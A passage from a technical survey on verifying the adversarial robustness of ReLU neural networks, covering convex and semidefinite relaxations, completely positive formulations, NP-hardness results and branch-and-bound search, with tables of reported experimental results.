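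Their dual also covers activation functions other than the ReLU, since each neuron only requires a maximization over one number. The uncertainty set can be any bounded set on which a linear function is easy to maximize. For example, it could let an attacker change at most k pixels by at most ε each, even though this set is not convex.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Dvijotham and colleagues derive their dual from the original, non-convex problem instead of the triangle relaxation, but they prove that for ReLU networks the two duals are equivalent, so theirs gives no tighter bound. A neuron enters the dual only through the maximum of a linear function over the allowed pairs of input and output. Over the triangle, a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, and all three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, so the maximum is the same for the graph as for the triangle. In the two-neuron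 example, no multipliers can give a bound below 1.5.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) extends this result to many other activation functions and shows that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same value under mild conditions. Interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly, the dual network and the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues therefore cannot give a tighter bound than the best relaxation that treats each neuron separately.

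Salman and colleagues then measured how far this limit is from the true value. They solved the linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron exactly, then used these bounds to solve the relaxed problem for the scores. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for small fully connected networks on MNIST. Robust error is the percentage of test images that some perturbation within the given maximum-norm radius makes the network misclassify. The attack gives a lower bound on robust error, and the relaxations give upper bounds. Where the exact solver ran out of time on some images, the table gives a range.

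| Training | Hidden layers | Radius | Attack | Exact solver | Best relaxation | Dual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 × 100 | 0.03 | 20.4 | 20.4–48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| Adversarial | 1 × 500 | 0.1 | 11.5 | 14.4–30.8 | 60.1 | 67.5 |
| Adversarial | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 15.9 | 16.3–34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| On the dual network's bound | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| On the dual network's bound | 2 × 100 | 0.3 | 57.3 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 66.9 |

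For the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers, the exact solver proved that at most 34.4 percent of images are vulnerable, but the best relaxation left 61.6 percent uncertified. So at least 27 percent of the test images are safe, but no relaxation of this type can prove it. Solving the relaxation exactly improves on the single backward pass by 10 percentage points, much less than the remaining gap.

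In a second experiment, which included convolutional networks, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest safe radius around ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius the relaxations could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Part of this gap may come from attacks that missed closer adversarial examples.

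### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

The triangle treats a neuron's input z as a single number, but z is a weighted sum of many earlier outputs. Relaxing the ReLU as a function of all those outputs can give a smaller region. For example, let a neuron compute max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. Its input lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle allows any output up to (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, this limit is ½, although the neuron's output is 0. The output a also satisfies a ≤ x₁ and a ≤ x₂ for every input in the box, and the second inequality reduces the limit at this point to 0.

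*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses a tighter relaxation for single neurons to get past the limit found by Salman and colleagues. In its tests, a fast propagation method built on this relaxation certified more inputs than any method bound by that limit could. The tighter relaxation does not help with the two-neuron example, because each neuron there has only one input and the triangle is already the smallest convex region.

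### Relaxing several neurons together

The error in the two-neuron example comes from treating the neurons separately. At δ = ½, the relaxation allows the first output to be ¾ while the second is 0. Yet the two inputs always differ by ½, and a ReLU never increases a difference, so the outputs satisfy

a₁ − a₂ ≤ ½.

Adding this inequality to the relaxation makes it exact, because 2a₁ − 3a₂ = 2(a₁ − a₂) − a₂ ≤ 1. Multi-neuron relaxations search for such joint constraints within groups of neurons. The number of possible groups grows quickly with layer size, so in practice these methods select only some groups.

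Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build test networks around this weakness. In one design, pairs of neurons receive the same signal s with different biases, b > c. The true class's score is a positive constant plus the average of the differences max(0, s + b) − max(0, s + c). Every difference is at least zero, so the network is robust for any radius. A relaxation that treats the two neurons separately can make the difference negative. For example, with s between −1 and 1, b = ½ and c = 0, the triangle relaxations allow a difference of −¼, so the certificate fails if the constant is too small.

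In another design by Troxell and colleagues, at least one neuron of each pair is active for every allowed perturbation, although each neuron is unstable on its own. The designs are provably robust, so when a verifier fails to certify one, the cause cannot be a real adversarial example. The tests also exposed problems with numerical tolerances and a programming error in popular verifiers.

Joint constraints do not fully remove the barrier. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations remain incomplete no matter how many resources they are given. The counterexample to the lemma of Bertsimas and colleagues, a small network with two hidden layers, shows how this can happen when a method relaxes one layer at a time. Its maximum output is 0, but two reachable pairs of inputs to the second layer have a midpoint at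 which the output would be ½. Any convex region that contains all reachable pairs also contains this midpoint, so even a perfect joint relaxation of each layer cannot give a bound below ½.

Splitting the interval at δ = 0 solves the problem in this network because the first layer is affine on each half, so the reachable pairs from each half form a convex set. The 2024 paper proves that multi-neuron relaxations become complete if one divides the domain into suitable convex pieces or first rewrites the network as an equivalent one, and that in both cases they can do more than single-neuron relaxations. Such a split brings back some of the combinatorial search that relaxations were meant to avoid.

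The shape of the uncertainty set also affects how tight the relaxation is. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of looseness. The first is enclosing the reachable neuron inputs in a simpler set, and the second is choosing poor lines over that set. When the simpler set is a box, α-CROWN's optimized slopes eliminate the second but not the first. The first can be severe for Euclidean perturbations, because the box around an n-dimensional ball reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does, or 28 times as far in 784 dimensions.

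Chiu and colleagues instead keep the image of the previous layer's set under the affine map and construct the lines using a simplified semidefinite condition. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without limits on their sensitivity to the input, they report that verified accuracy improved by 17 to 57.5 percent over earlier methods. These results are for Euclidean balls and do not establish how much the method would gain for the maximum norm, where boxes fit the input set exactly.

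### Training on a relaxation

A relaxation can also provide the training loss, like the bound of Bertsimas and colleagues. The dual network's bound, including the limits l and u, is differentiable in θ almost everywhere, so gradient descent can minimize it without storing dual variables for each data point.

Wong and Kolter trained small networks this way in 2018. The table gives error rates in percent, all for maximum-norm perturbations. The last column is a guaranteed upper limit on the error under any attack within the radius.

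| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary training, no attack | Robust training, no attack | Robust training, attacked | Robust training, certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.80 | 4.11 | 5.82 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36 | 21.73 | 31.63 | 34.53 |
| Human activity (sensor data) | 0.05 | 4.95 | 7.80 | 21.52 | 21.90 |
| Street-view house numbers | 0.01 | 16.01 | 20.38 | 33.74 | 40.67 |

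The MNIST network trained for robustness has a certified accuracy of 94.18 percent at radius 0.1. The same bound certified no images for the ordinary MNIST network, and attacks raised that network's error to 81.68 percent. On Fashion MNIST, training for the guarantee more than doubled the error on unperturbed images.

The limits for the hidden layers take the most computation because they require a separate pass for each input dimension and each unstable neuron. Training on MNIST for 100 epochs took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter considered the direct method infeasible for ImageNet, whose images are much larger.

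### Why a looser bound can train a better network

Training on a bound changes the network as well as the bound's value, and can produce a network for which the bound is nearly exact. In experiments by Salman and colleagues at radius 0.1, the gap between the best relaxation and the exact solver was at least 27 percentage points after adversarial training, but less than 3 points for a network of the same size trained on the dual network's bound. A bound's looseness on ordinary networks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training objective.

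Interval arithmetic is an extreme case that usually gives the loosest bounds, yet Salman and colleagues note that Sven Gowal and colleagues achieved state-of-the-art verified accuracy with it in 2018, after careful tuning. One advantage is speed, since computing the bounds takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. A centre m and a half-width r determine each layer's interval, and the affine map turns them into Wm + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

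Another advantage is that the interval bound changes continuously with the parameters, while a tighter bound may not. To see this, let the second kink of the two-neuron example move to a position t between −1 and 1. With a lower slope of α, the bound is

1 + 3αt + |1 − 3α|.

The smallest-area rule sets α = 1 for t < 0 and α = 0 for t > 0, so the bound jumps from 3 to 2 as t passes zero. The true maximum changes continuously, from 0 for negative t to 2t for positive t. A gradient computed just below zero contains no information about the jump. The interval bound is 2 throughout, and the common slope also gives a continuous bound, which is 1.5 at t = 0.

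The same example shows a drawback of interval training. The function g stays low for large δ because the second neuron cancels part of the first neuron's output. Interval arithmetic ignores this cancellation, so training can lower the bound only by reducing the first neuron's contribution. A network with little cancellation has tight interval bounds, but it may fit the data less well.

Salman and colleagues nevertheless expect tighter estimates to give better results in all cases. Their expectation holds for certifying a fixed network, because a tighter bound can only add certificates. For training, the success of loose interval bounds is evidence against it. So is a regression test by Gorissen and den Hertog, in which the tighter bound usually gave the less robust line.

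## Semidefinite and completely positive formulations

Relaxing each neuron separately is inaccurate because all the neurons depend on the same perturbation. Semidefinite relaxations link the neurons by adding variables for the products of their values. The completely positive formulation uses stricter constraints to turn the inner maximization into a convex problem with no gap, but it is still intractable.

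### A ReLU as quadratic constraints

A neuron with input z has the output a = max(0, z) exactly when

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a·(a − z) = 0.

The equation a(a − z) = 0 allows only a = 0 or a = z, and the inequalities a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z require a to be the larger of the two. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, combine this encoding with quadratic constraints on the input, such as δ² ≤ ε² in place of −ε ≤ δ ≤ ε. Maximizing a score difference under these constraints is equivalent to the original problem and just as hard to solve.

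The next step, called lifting, replaces products of variables with new variables. Let v be a vector containing the number 1, the perturbation and all the neuron outputs. The matrix P = vvᵀ contains every product of two entries of v, and all the constraints are linear in the entries of P. A matrix with 1 in its top left corner has the form vvᵀ exactly when it is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalue) and has rank one. Raghunathan and colleagues drop the rank condition, which is the only non-convex requirement. This leaves a semidefinite program whose maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum.

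Every positive semidefinite matrix with 1 in the corner contains the average pairwise products of the entries of some random vector v. Requiring the matrix to have rank one makes v fixed. The relaxation drops this requirement, so it can mix several scenarios, and the constraints need to hold only on average.

In the two-neuron example on the interval from −1 to 1, the semidefinite bound on 2a₁ − 3a₂ is 1.5, the same as the linear relaxation's, while the true maximum is 1. A mixture of two scenarios attains this bound, with δ = 1 with probability ¾ and δ = −1 with probability ¼. The first neuron's output is correct in both scenarios, a₁ = max(0, δ), and the second's is a₂ = 0. At δ = 1 the second output should be ½, but its input, δ − ½, averages zero over the mixture, so a₂ ≥ δ − ½ holds on average, as do all the other constraints. The objective averages 1.5, and no other mixture does better.

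### Maximum cut on the triangle graph

Michel Goemans and David Williamson used the same kind of relaxation for maximum cut in 1995. Each vertex i gets a sign δᵢ = ±1, and an edge between i and j contributes (1 − δᵢδⱼ)/2 to the cut. The relaxation replaces each product δᵢδⱼ with the entry Pᵢⱼ of a positive semidefinite matrix with ones on its diagonal.

For the triangle graph, the average of (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃)² cannot be negative, so

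3 + 2·(P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃) ≥ 0.

The three products therefore sum to at least −3/2, so the cut is at most (3 + 3/2)/2 = 2.25. A matrix with −½ in every off-diagonal position attains this bound. No cut attains it, because three signs, each ±1, cannot sum to zero. The largest cut has 2 edges, so 2.25 is a tighter bound than the termwise bound of 3.

Goemans and Williamson proved that the largest cut is at least 0.878 times their bound if no edge has a negative weight. This guarantee does not hold for ReLU networks in general, since the ratio in the two-neuron example is only 2/3.

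The bound also depends on how the function is encoded. If we write the same cut function as a ReLU network that sums the terms |δᵢ − δⱼ|/2, the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues gives 2.60 instead of 2.25. The table compares this relaxation with the linear one. All perturbation entries δᵢ lie between −1 and 1.

| Function | Linear relaxation | Semidefinite relaxation | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
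| Two-neuron example | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| max(0, δ₁ + δ₂) + max(0, δ₁ − δ₂) | 3 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Cut function of the triangle graph | 3 | 2.60 | 2 |

Raghunathan and colleagues use the function in the second row to show how the semidefinite relaxation couples neurons. They also prove that its advantage over the linear relaxation can grow with network size. For one hidden layer with m neurons, d inputs between −1 and 1, random weights of ±1 and output weights of 1, the linear bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m and d grow together, the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound grows at least as fast as √d.

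For a single neuron, the linear "triangle" relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one. If the neuron's input lies between −1 and 3 and averages 0, the triangle allows an average output of at most 0.75, but the semidefinite constraints allow 0.87. Ben Batten and colleagues therefore added the upper edge of the triangle to the semidefinite relaxation in 2021.

### Tightness and cost on trained networks

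Raghunathan and colleagues tested their bound on three fully connected MNIST networks, none of which had been trained on it. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, one trained on a bound on the network's gradient and the other with Wong and Kolter's method. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained adversarially. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each method left uncertified at a maximum-norm radius of 0.1, with the error under attack as a lower limit.

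| Method | Trained on a gradient bound | Trained with Wong and Kolter's method | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 15 | 18 | 9 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Linear relaxation | 97 | 22 | 100 |
| Gradient bound | 35 | 93 | not applicable |

The semidefinite bound was tighter even on the networks trained to suit one of the other bounds. The linear relaxation failed completely on the third network partly because it used loose interval limits for the hidden layers. With tighter limits, Salman and colleagues got better results on other adversarially trained networks. The semidefinite relaxation used the same interval limits, and without the constraints from them on the hidden layers, it left more than 90 percent of images uncertified.

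The computation took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 minutes for the linear relaxation. With 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, the matrix P has about 826,000 distinct entries, and the time for each step of a standard interior-point solver grows with the cube of the matrix's width. Like any convex relaxation, this one has a dual that could be merged with the outer minimization. But training on MNIST this way would add 540,000 semidefinite constraints, one for each combination of image and wrong class, each on a matrix with 1,285 rows.

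### An exact convex problem

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) closes the gap with a stricter condition on the matrix. It first writes the problem so that no variable is negative. Each neuron gets a positive part a = max(0, z) and a negative part b = max(0, −z), so that z = a − b and ab = 0. Slack variables, such as s = ε − δ, turn the input limits into equations.

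They then require the lifted matrix to be completely positive, which means that it is a sum of matrices vvᵀ in which no entry of any v is negative. In terms of scenarios, every variable must be non-negative in every scenario, not just on average. This makes the formulation exact for three reasons:

- *Linear equations.* Each equation w·v = c comes with a second one, which sets the average of (w·v)² to c². A quantity with mean c and mean square c² has no variance, so the equation holds in every scenario.
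- *ReLUs.* The average of ab is zero, and ab is never negative, so it is zero in every scenario.
- *The objective.* Every scenario is now a correct pass through the network from an allowed input. The objective is an average of values that the network actually attains, so it cannot exceed the true maximum.

The mixture that gave 1.5 in the two-neuron example is no longer allowed because, at δ = 1, the second neuron's negative part would have to be a₂ − (δ − ½) = −½.

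The result covers any bounded input set with flat faces, including maximum-norm and sum-norm balls. The objective and every constraint except complete positivity are linear, and the completely positive matrices form a convex set, so the problem is convex. It also has no relaxation gap for any ReLU network.

The completely positive formulation is nevertheless intractable, because testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Convex optimization is efficient only if we can efficiently check whether a point is feasible and, if it is not, find a hyperplane that separates it from the feasible set. The concave envelope of the network posed the same difficulty. The dual is a minimization, as a robust counterpart requires, but it is also intractable because it requires a matrix to be copositive (vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every non-negative v), and testing this is co-NP-complete.

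### Doubly non-negative relaxations

The exact problem suggests a tighter relaxation. A matrix is doubly non-negative if it is positive semidefinite and has no negative entry. Every completely positive matrix has both properties, which are easy to check, so the three sets of matrices are nested:

completely positive ⊆ doubly non-negative ⊆ positive semidefinite.

With the same linear constraints, a larger set gives a bound at least as high. The doubly non-negative condition requires every product to be non-negative on average, but individual scenarios may still contain negative values.

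This is enough to make the bound exact for the two-neuron example. The two inputs differ by ½, so a₁ − b₁ − a₂ + b₂ = ½. Multiplying by b₂ − b₁ and using a₁b₁ = a₂b₂ = 0 gives

½·(b₂ − b₁) = (b₂ − b₁)² + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁.

In the relaxation, this equation holds on average. The average square is non-negative because the matrix is positive semidefinite, and the other two terms are non-negative because the matrix has non-negative entries. Hence b₂ ≥ b₁ on average, and a₁ − a₂ ≤ ½. This is the joint constraint that made the linear relaxation exact, but here it follows from the conditions on the matrix and doesn't have to be found and added by hand. The mixture with the value 1.5 violates the new condition, since its average of a₁b₂ is −3/8.

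Brown and colleagues tested the relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 neurons and one output, using mixed-integer solutions as the ground truth. The relaxation was often exact, while that of Raghunathan and colleagues never was. Removing the constraint that the products be non-negative typically made the bound useless, with relative errors of at least 243. Removing the squared versions of the network's equations had a similar effect.

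The doubly non-negative problem takes even more computation to solve than the ordinary semidefinite one because it has more variables and constraints. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation with Burer and Monteiro's low-rank factorization. It writes the n × n matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, and optimizes over Y. This reduces the number of unknowns from about n² to 2n, and the matrix is automatically positive semidefinite.

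However, the problem in Y is non-convex, and a solver may stop at a local maximum. The value there can be below the true worst case, so it is a safe bound only once the solution is proved to be a global maximum of the relaxation. If the Lagrange multipliers at the solution make a certain matrix positive semidefinite, weak duality shows that no feasible matrix has a higher value. For the ordinary semidefinite relaxation, the multipliers are usually unique, so one check is enough. Here, the many non-negativity constraints allow more than one set of multipliers, and the set that the solver returns may fail the test even if the solution is global. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all valid multipliers for those that make the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible.

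On the 10-neuron networks that Brown and colleagues had used, the factorized method matched the exact answer in 95 percent of cases, and the search certified every match. Zhang and colleagues then tested 100 random networks per configuration, varying either the width of the hidden layer or the number of four-neuron hidden layers. The method reached the relaxation's global optimum in 84 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the configuration. The relaxation was exact in all but two cases, so most failures came from local maxima. The search never certified a suboptimal solution.

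These networks are tiny and untrained, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays exact for larger, trained ones. The speed advantage is also incomplete. In a timing test on networks with k hidden layers of k neurons each, the direct solver ran out of memory at k = 11 (121 hidden neurons), while the factorized method's running time grew much more slowly. But the test used a single input point and did not include computing the certificate. Finding the multipliers for the certificate means solving a semidefinite program as large as the relaxation, and Zhang and colleagues leave a faster version to future work.

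The doubly non-negative relaxation is the lowest level of a hierarchy that Pablo Parrilo introduced in 2000. Higher levels are tighter but require more computation. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies when the second level of a related hierarchy is exact. Its condition is that the hidden neurons split into separate groups, each with at most two neurons that share inputs. A fully connected layer with more than two neurons does not satisfy this condition.

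### Cheaper semidefinite constraints

Other recent methods keep only part of the semidefinite relaxation. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, add variables for selected products only. For each selected pair of variables, they require a 2 × 2 block of the matrix to be positive semidefinite. This is a second-order cone constraint, which takes much less computation than constraining the full matrix. With the same limits on the neurons, the bound lies between the linear and the semidefinite one. They also compute faster bounds first and use slower ones only for the wrong classes not yet ruled out. On a fully connected MNIST network, this method certified as many images as the full semidefinite relaxation and cut the average time by up to 86 percent.

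*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) covers all wrong classes with a single semidefinite program. It adds a variable βⱼ for each wrong class, equal to 1 for the class with the largest score difference and 0 for the others. Earlier methods would solve 999 programs for an image from a dataset with 1,000 classes. The paper also removes neurons that cannot switch between active and inactive within U.

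Methods for Euclidean perturbations have handled the largest networks so far. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the limit of full semidefinite solvers at about 10,000 neurons. They instead derive the dual of a semidefinite relaxation for each layer by hand. The resulting formula has one extra multiplier per layer and tightens the affine bounds that α-CROWN passes backward through the network.

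For example, let two neurons have inputs z₁ and z₂ in the Euclidean ball of radius 1. α-CROWN encloses the ball in a box and uses the bound

max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) ≤ ½·(z₁ + z₂) + 1.

On the ball itself, the constant 1 can be lowered to 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, and the new formula gives this value. With n neurons, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n.

Chiu and colleagues' 2026 affine-image method replaces a large semidefinite condition with scaled diagonal dominance. In its simplest form, this requires each diagonal entry of a matrix to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which guarantees that the matrix is positive semidefinite. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images that each method certified. The column "with branching" adds a search that splits neurons into on and off cases, and the last column gives an upper limit on the percentage,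 obtained from attacks. The first two networks were trained to limit their sensitivity to the input.

| Network | Euclidean radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | With branching | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 2.5 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
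| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, ordinary training | 8/255 | 5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, adversarial training | 32/255 | 0.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |

The large CIFAR-10 network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, far more than a full semidefinite solver can handle. The affine-image method took about 8 seconds per image on this network, or 14 seconds with branching. On the last two networks, at least 14 percent of the images remained undecided even with branching.

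Only the first network has a direct comparison with a full semidefinite solver, and the result is doubtful. The 2025 paper reports that the full solver certified 53 percent of the images in about 0.3 hours each, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5 percent in 2.5 seconds each. But the 2026 paper, which says it uses the same networks, radii and settings, finds attacks that leave at most 50.5 percent of the images robust. If the images are also the same, the full solver must have certified some that are not robust.

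## Exact search and the complexity of the problem

Every tractable relaxation leaves some safe predictions uncertified. An exact method can determine whether these predictions are safe by searching over the on/off states of the neurons. The search can take exponential time, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think no algorithm avoids this for every network. But for many trained networks, the search finishes within minutes.

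### NP-completeness and hardness of approximation

Certification means determining whether any perturbation in U makes a score difference positive. If U is a maximum-norm or sum-norm ball, this problem is in NP because, given the on/off state of every neuron at a harmful perturbation, one linear program can confirm that such a perturbation exists. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and outputs, a setting that includes maximum-norm balls. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later showed that it remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

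An encoding of 3-SAT shows why. This problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, so that U is a maximum-norm ball of radius ½. For 0/1 inputs, the neuron

max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

equals 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. To rule out fractional inputs, add the penalty max(0, xᵢ) − 2·max(0, xᵢ − ½) for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The score difference is ½ minus all the clause neurons and minus a large multiple of the penalties. It is positive somewhere in U exactly when the formula has a solution. With v variables and c clauses, the network needs c + 2v hidden neurons.

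Approximating the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction can also be hard. Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate this size, measured in the sum norm, to within a factor of 0.99·ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

### Input dimension and depth

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs d. Their basic problem asks whether a network's output is positive for at least one input, with no restriction to a norm ball. The results also cover norm balls, because they include networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Halving the input of such a network halves its output, so any input with a positive output can be shrunk until it lies in a given ball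 around zero, whatever the norm or radius, and its output stays positive.

When the input dimension d is small, one can list the network's linear regions and solve a linear program in each. If every hidden layer has n neurons, the first divides the input space into at most about n^d regions, and each later layer can split each region into at most about n^d smaller ones. A network with H hidden layers therefore has at most about n^(Hd) regions. For fixed d and H, the running time is polynomial, but the exponent grows with d.

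Froese and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for a fixed depth if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that 3-SAT takes exponential time) holds. They start from the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes, one of each colour, in a graph whose nodes have k colours. They then build a network with only k inputs, one per colour, and number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs can identify an edge. The network's maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains such a group and at least 1 lower if it does not. A much faster method for low-dimensional networks would therefore find these groups faster than the hypothesis allows.

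Depth is a separate source of difficulty. Even with a single input, deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard when the number of layers is unlimited. Froese and colleagues also show that approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

These theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast for all networks, but their proofs use networks built from formulas and graphs, so they do not imply that a particular trained network is hard to analyse. The ACAS Xu networks, which recommend turns to avoid aircraft collisions, have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The counting argument allows up to 50³⁰ ≈ 10⁵¹ regions. Yet *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs each settled all 186 questions about these networks, with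 a limit of 116 seconds per question.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

A mixed-integer program can express the inner maximization exactly. Let a neuron have input z and output a, and let l < 0 < u be valid limits on z. The encoding adds a variable s that equals 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·s,  a ≤ z − l·(1 − s),  s ∈ {0, 1}.

If s = 0, the first and third constraints force a = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If s = 1, the second and fourth force a = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that these constraints describe the ReLU exactly, and that letting s take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation.

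In the two-neuron example on the interval from −1 to 1, this relaxation reaches its maximum of 1.5 at δ = ½, with s₁ = ¾ and s₂ = 0. The fractional value of s₁ shows that the error comes from the first neuron. Loose limits do not affect the exact answer, but they weaken the relaxation that the solver relies on. If the first neuron had limits of −10 and 10 instead of −1 and 1, the relaxed maximum would be 10.5, while the exact answer would still be 1.

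Stable neurons need no binary variable. With k unstable neurons, there are at most 2^k combinations to consider, so the cost depends more on k than on the size of the network. The number k also depends on how the network is written. An active neuron whose input lies between 1 and 3 outputs z, but

2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)

computes the same value with two unstable neurons. The competition included networks from a program called Relusplitter, which destabilizes neurons without changing the function that the network computes, in order to create harder tests.

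### Branch and bound

Branch and bound avoids trying every combination by discarding many of them at once. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Compute an upper bound on the score difference with a relaxation. If it is negative, the prediction is safe.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the perturbation that the relaxation suggests. If the network misclassifies it, the search ends with a counterexample.
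3. If not, choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two parts, one where its input is positive and one where it is negative. The neuron is linear in each part and no longer needs a relaxation.
4. Apply the same steps to each part. The prediction is safe once every part has a negative bound.

If the search splits every unstable neuron, the network is affine on each part, and linear programming finds the exact maximum there. The search therefore always ends in principle, but with k unstable neurons it may have to examine 2^k parts.

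In the two-neuron example, splitting the first neuron once closes the relaxation gap. For δ ≤ 0, both neurons are inactive, so the bound is 0. For δ ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs δ, and the relaxed problem maximizes 2δ − 3·max(0, δ − ½), giving a bound of 1. If the full score difference is g(δ) − 1.2, the two bounds become −1.2 and −0.2. Both are negative, so the prediction is certified, whereas the triangle relaxation alone gave a bound of 0.3.

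The choice of neuron matters, because splitting the second neuron leaves a bound of 1.5 on both sides unless the program also recomputes the limits of the first. Trying every candidate would be too slow, so a common rule, which Fukuda and colleagues adapt, uses the Lagrangian dual to estimate the benefit of splitting each neuron. The dual bound is a sum that includes one term for each neuron, and the program has already computed these terms. In the example, the first neuron's term is 1 and the second's is 0, so the rule picks the first.

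### Split constraints as dual multipliers

Backward bound propagation is much faster than solving a linear program for every part, but it finishes by maximizing an affine function over all of U, including perturbations outside the part. The α,β-CROWN program, which won the 2026 competition, corrects this with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron.

On the active side, z ≥ 0, so adding β·z to the objective cannot lower its value at any perturbation in that part. On the inactive side, the program adds −β·z. By weak duality, every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. The extra term fits easily into the dual network of Wong and Kolter, where an active neuron has the multiplier v = p and an inactive one has v = 0. After a split, these become v = p + β and v = −β. The program improves β and the slopes α together by gradient steps, and it can process many parts at once on a graphics processor.

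The table shows the best bounds on g for the two-neuron example.

| Neuron split | Treatment of the split | Inactive side | Active side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ignored in the final maximization | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Ignored in the final maximization | 2 | 4.5 |
| Second | Multiplier β | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | Multiplier β and new limits for the first neuron | 1 | 1 |

Ignoring the constraints introduced by splitting the second neuron gives worse bounds than the 1.5 from before the split. For example, on the active side the second neuron's output is exactly δ − ½, so the objective becomes 2.5 − 2δ. This reaches 4.5 at δ = −1, where the second neuron is inactive. Adding 2·(δ − ½), which is nonnegative on the active side, cancels the slope and gives a bound of 1.5.

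The search thus uses duality to compute bounds and splitting to close the remaining gap. Its result holds for only one data point and one θ, so it does not provide a robust counterpart that training could minimize.

Multipliers can also prove that a part is empty. In the example, no perturbation makes the first neuron inactive and the second active, because that would require δ ≤ 0 and δ ≥ ½. Adding the two inequalities, each with multiplier 1, gives the contradiction ½ ≤ 0. By Farkas's lemma, every infeasible system of linear inequalities has such a proof, and at most d + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero if the system has d variables. Gokavarapu proposes storing these multipliers as fractions for every discarded part, so that a small independent program can check the whole proof in exact arithmetic without trusting the solver.

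### Cutting planes and domain clipping

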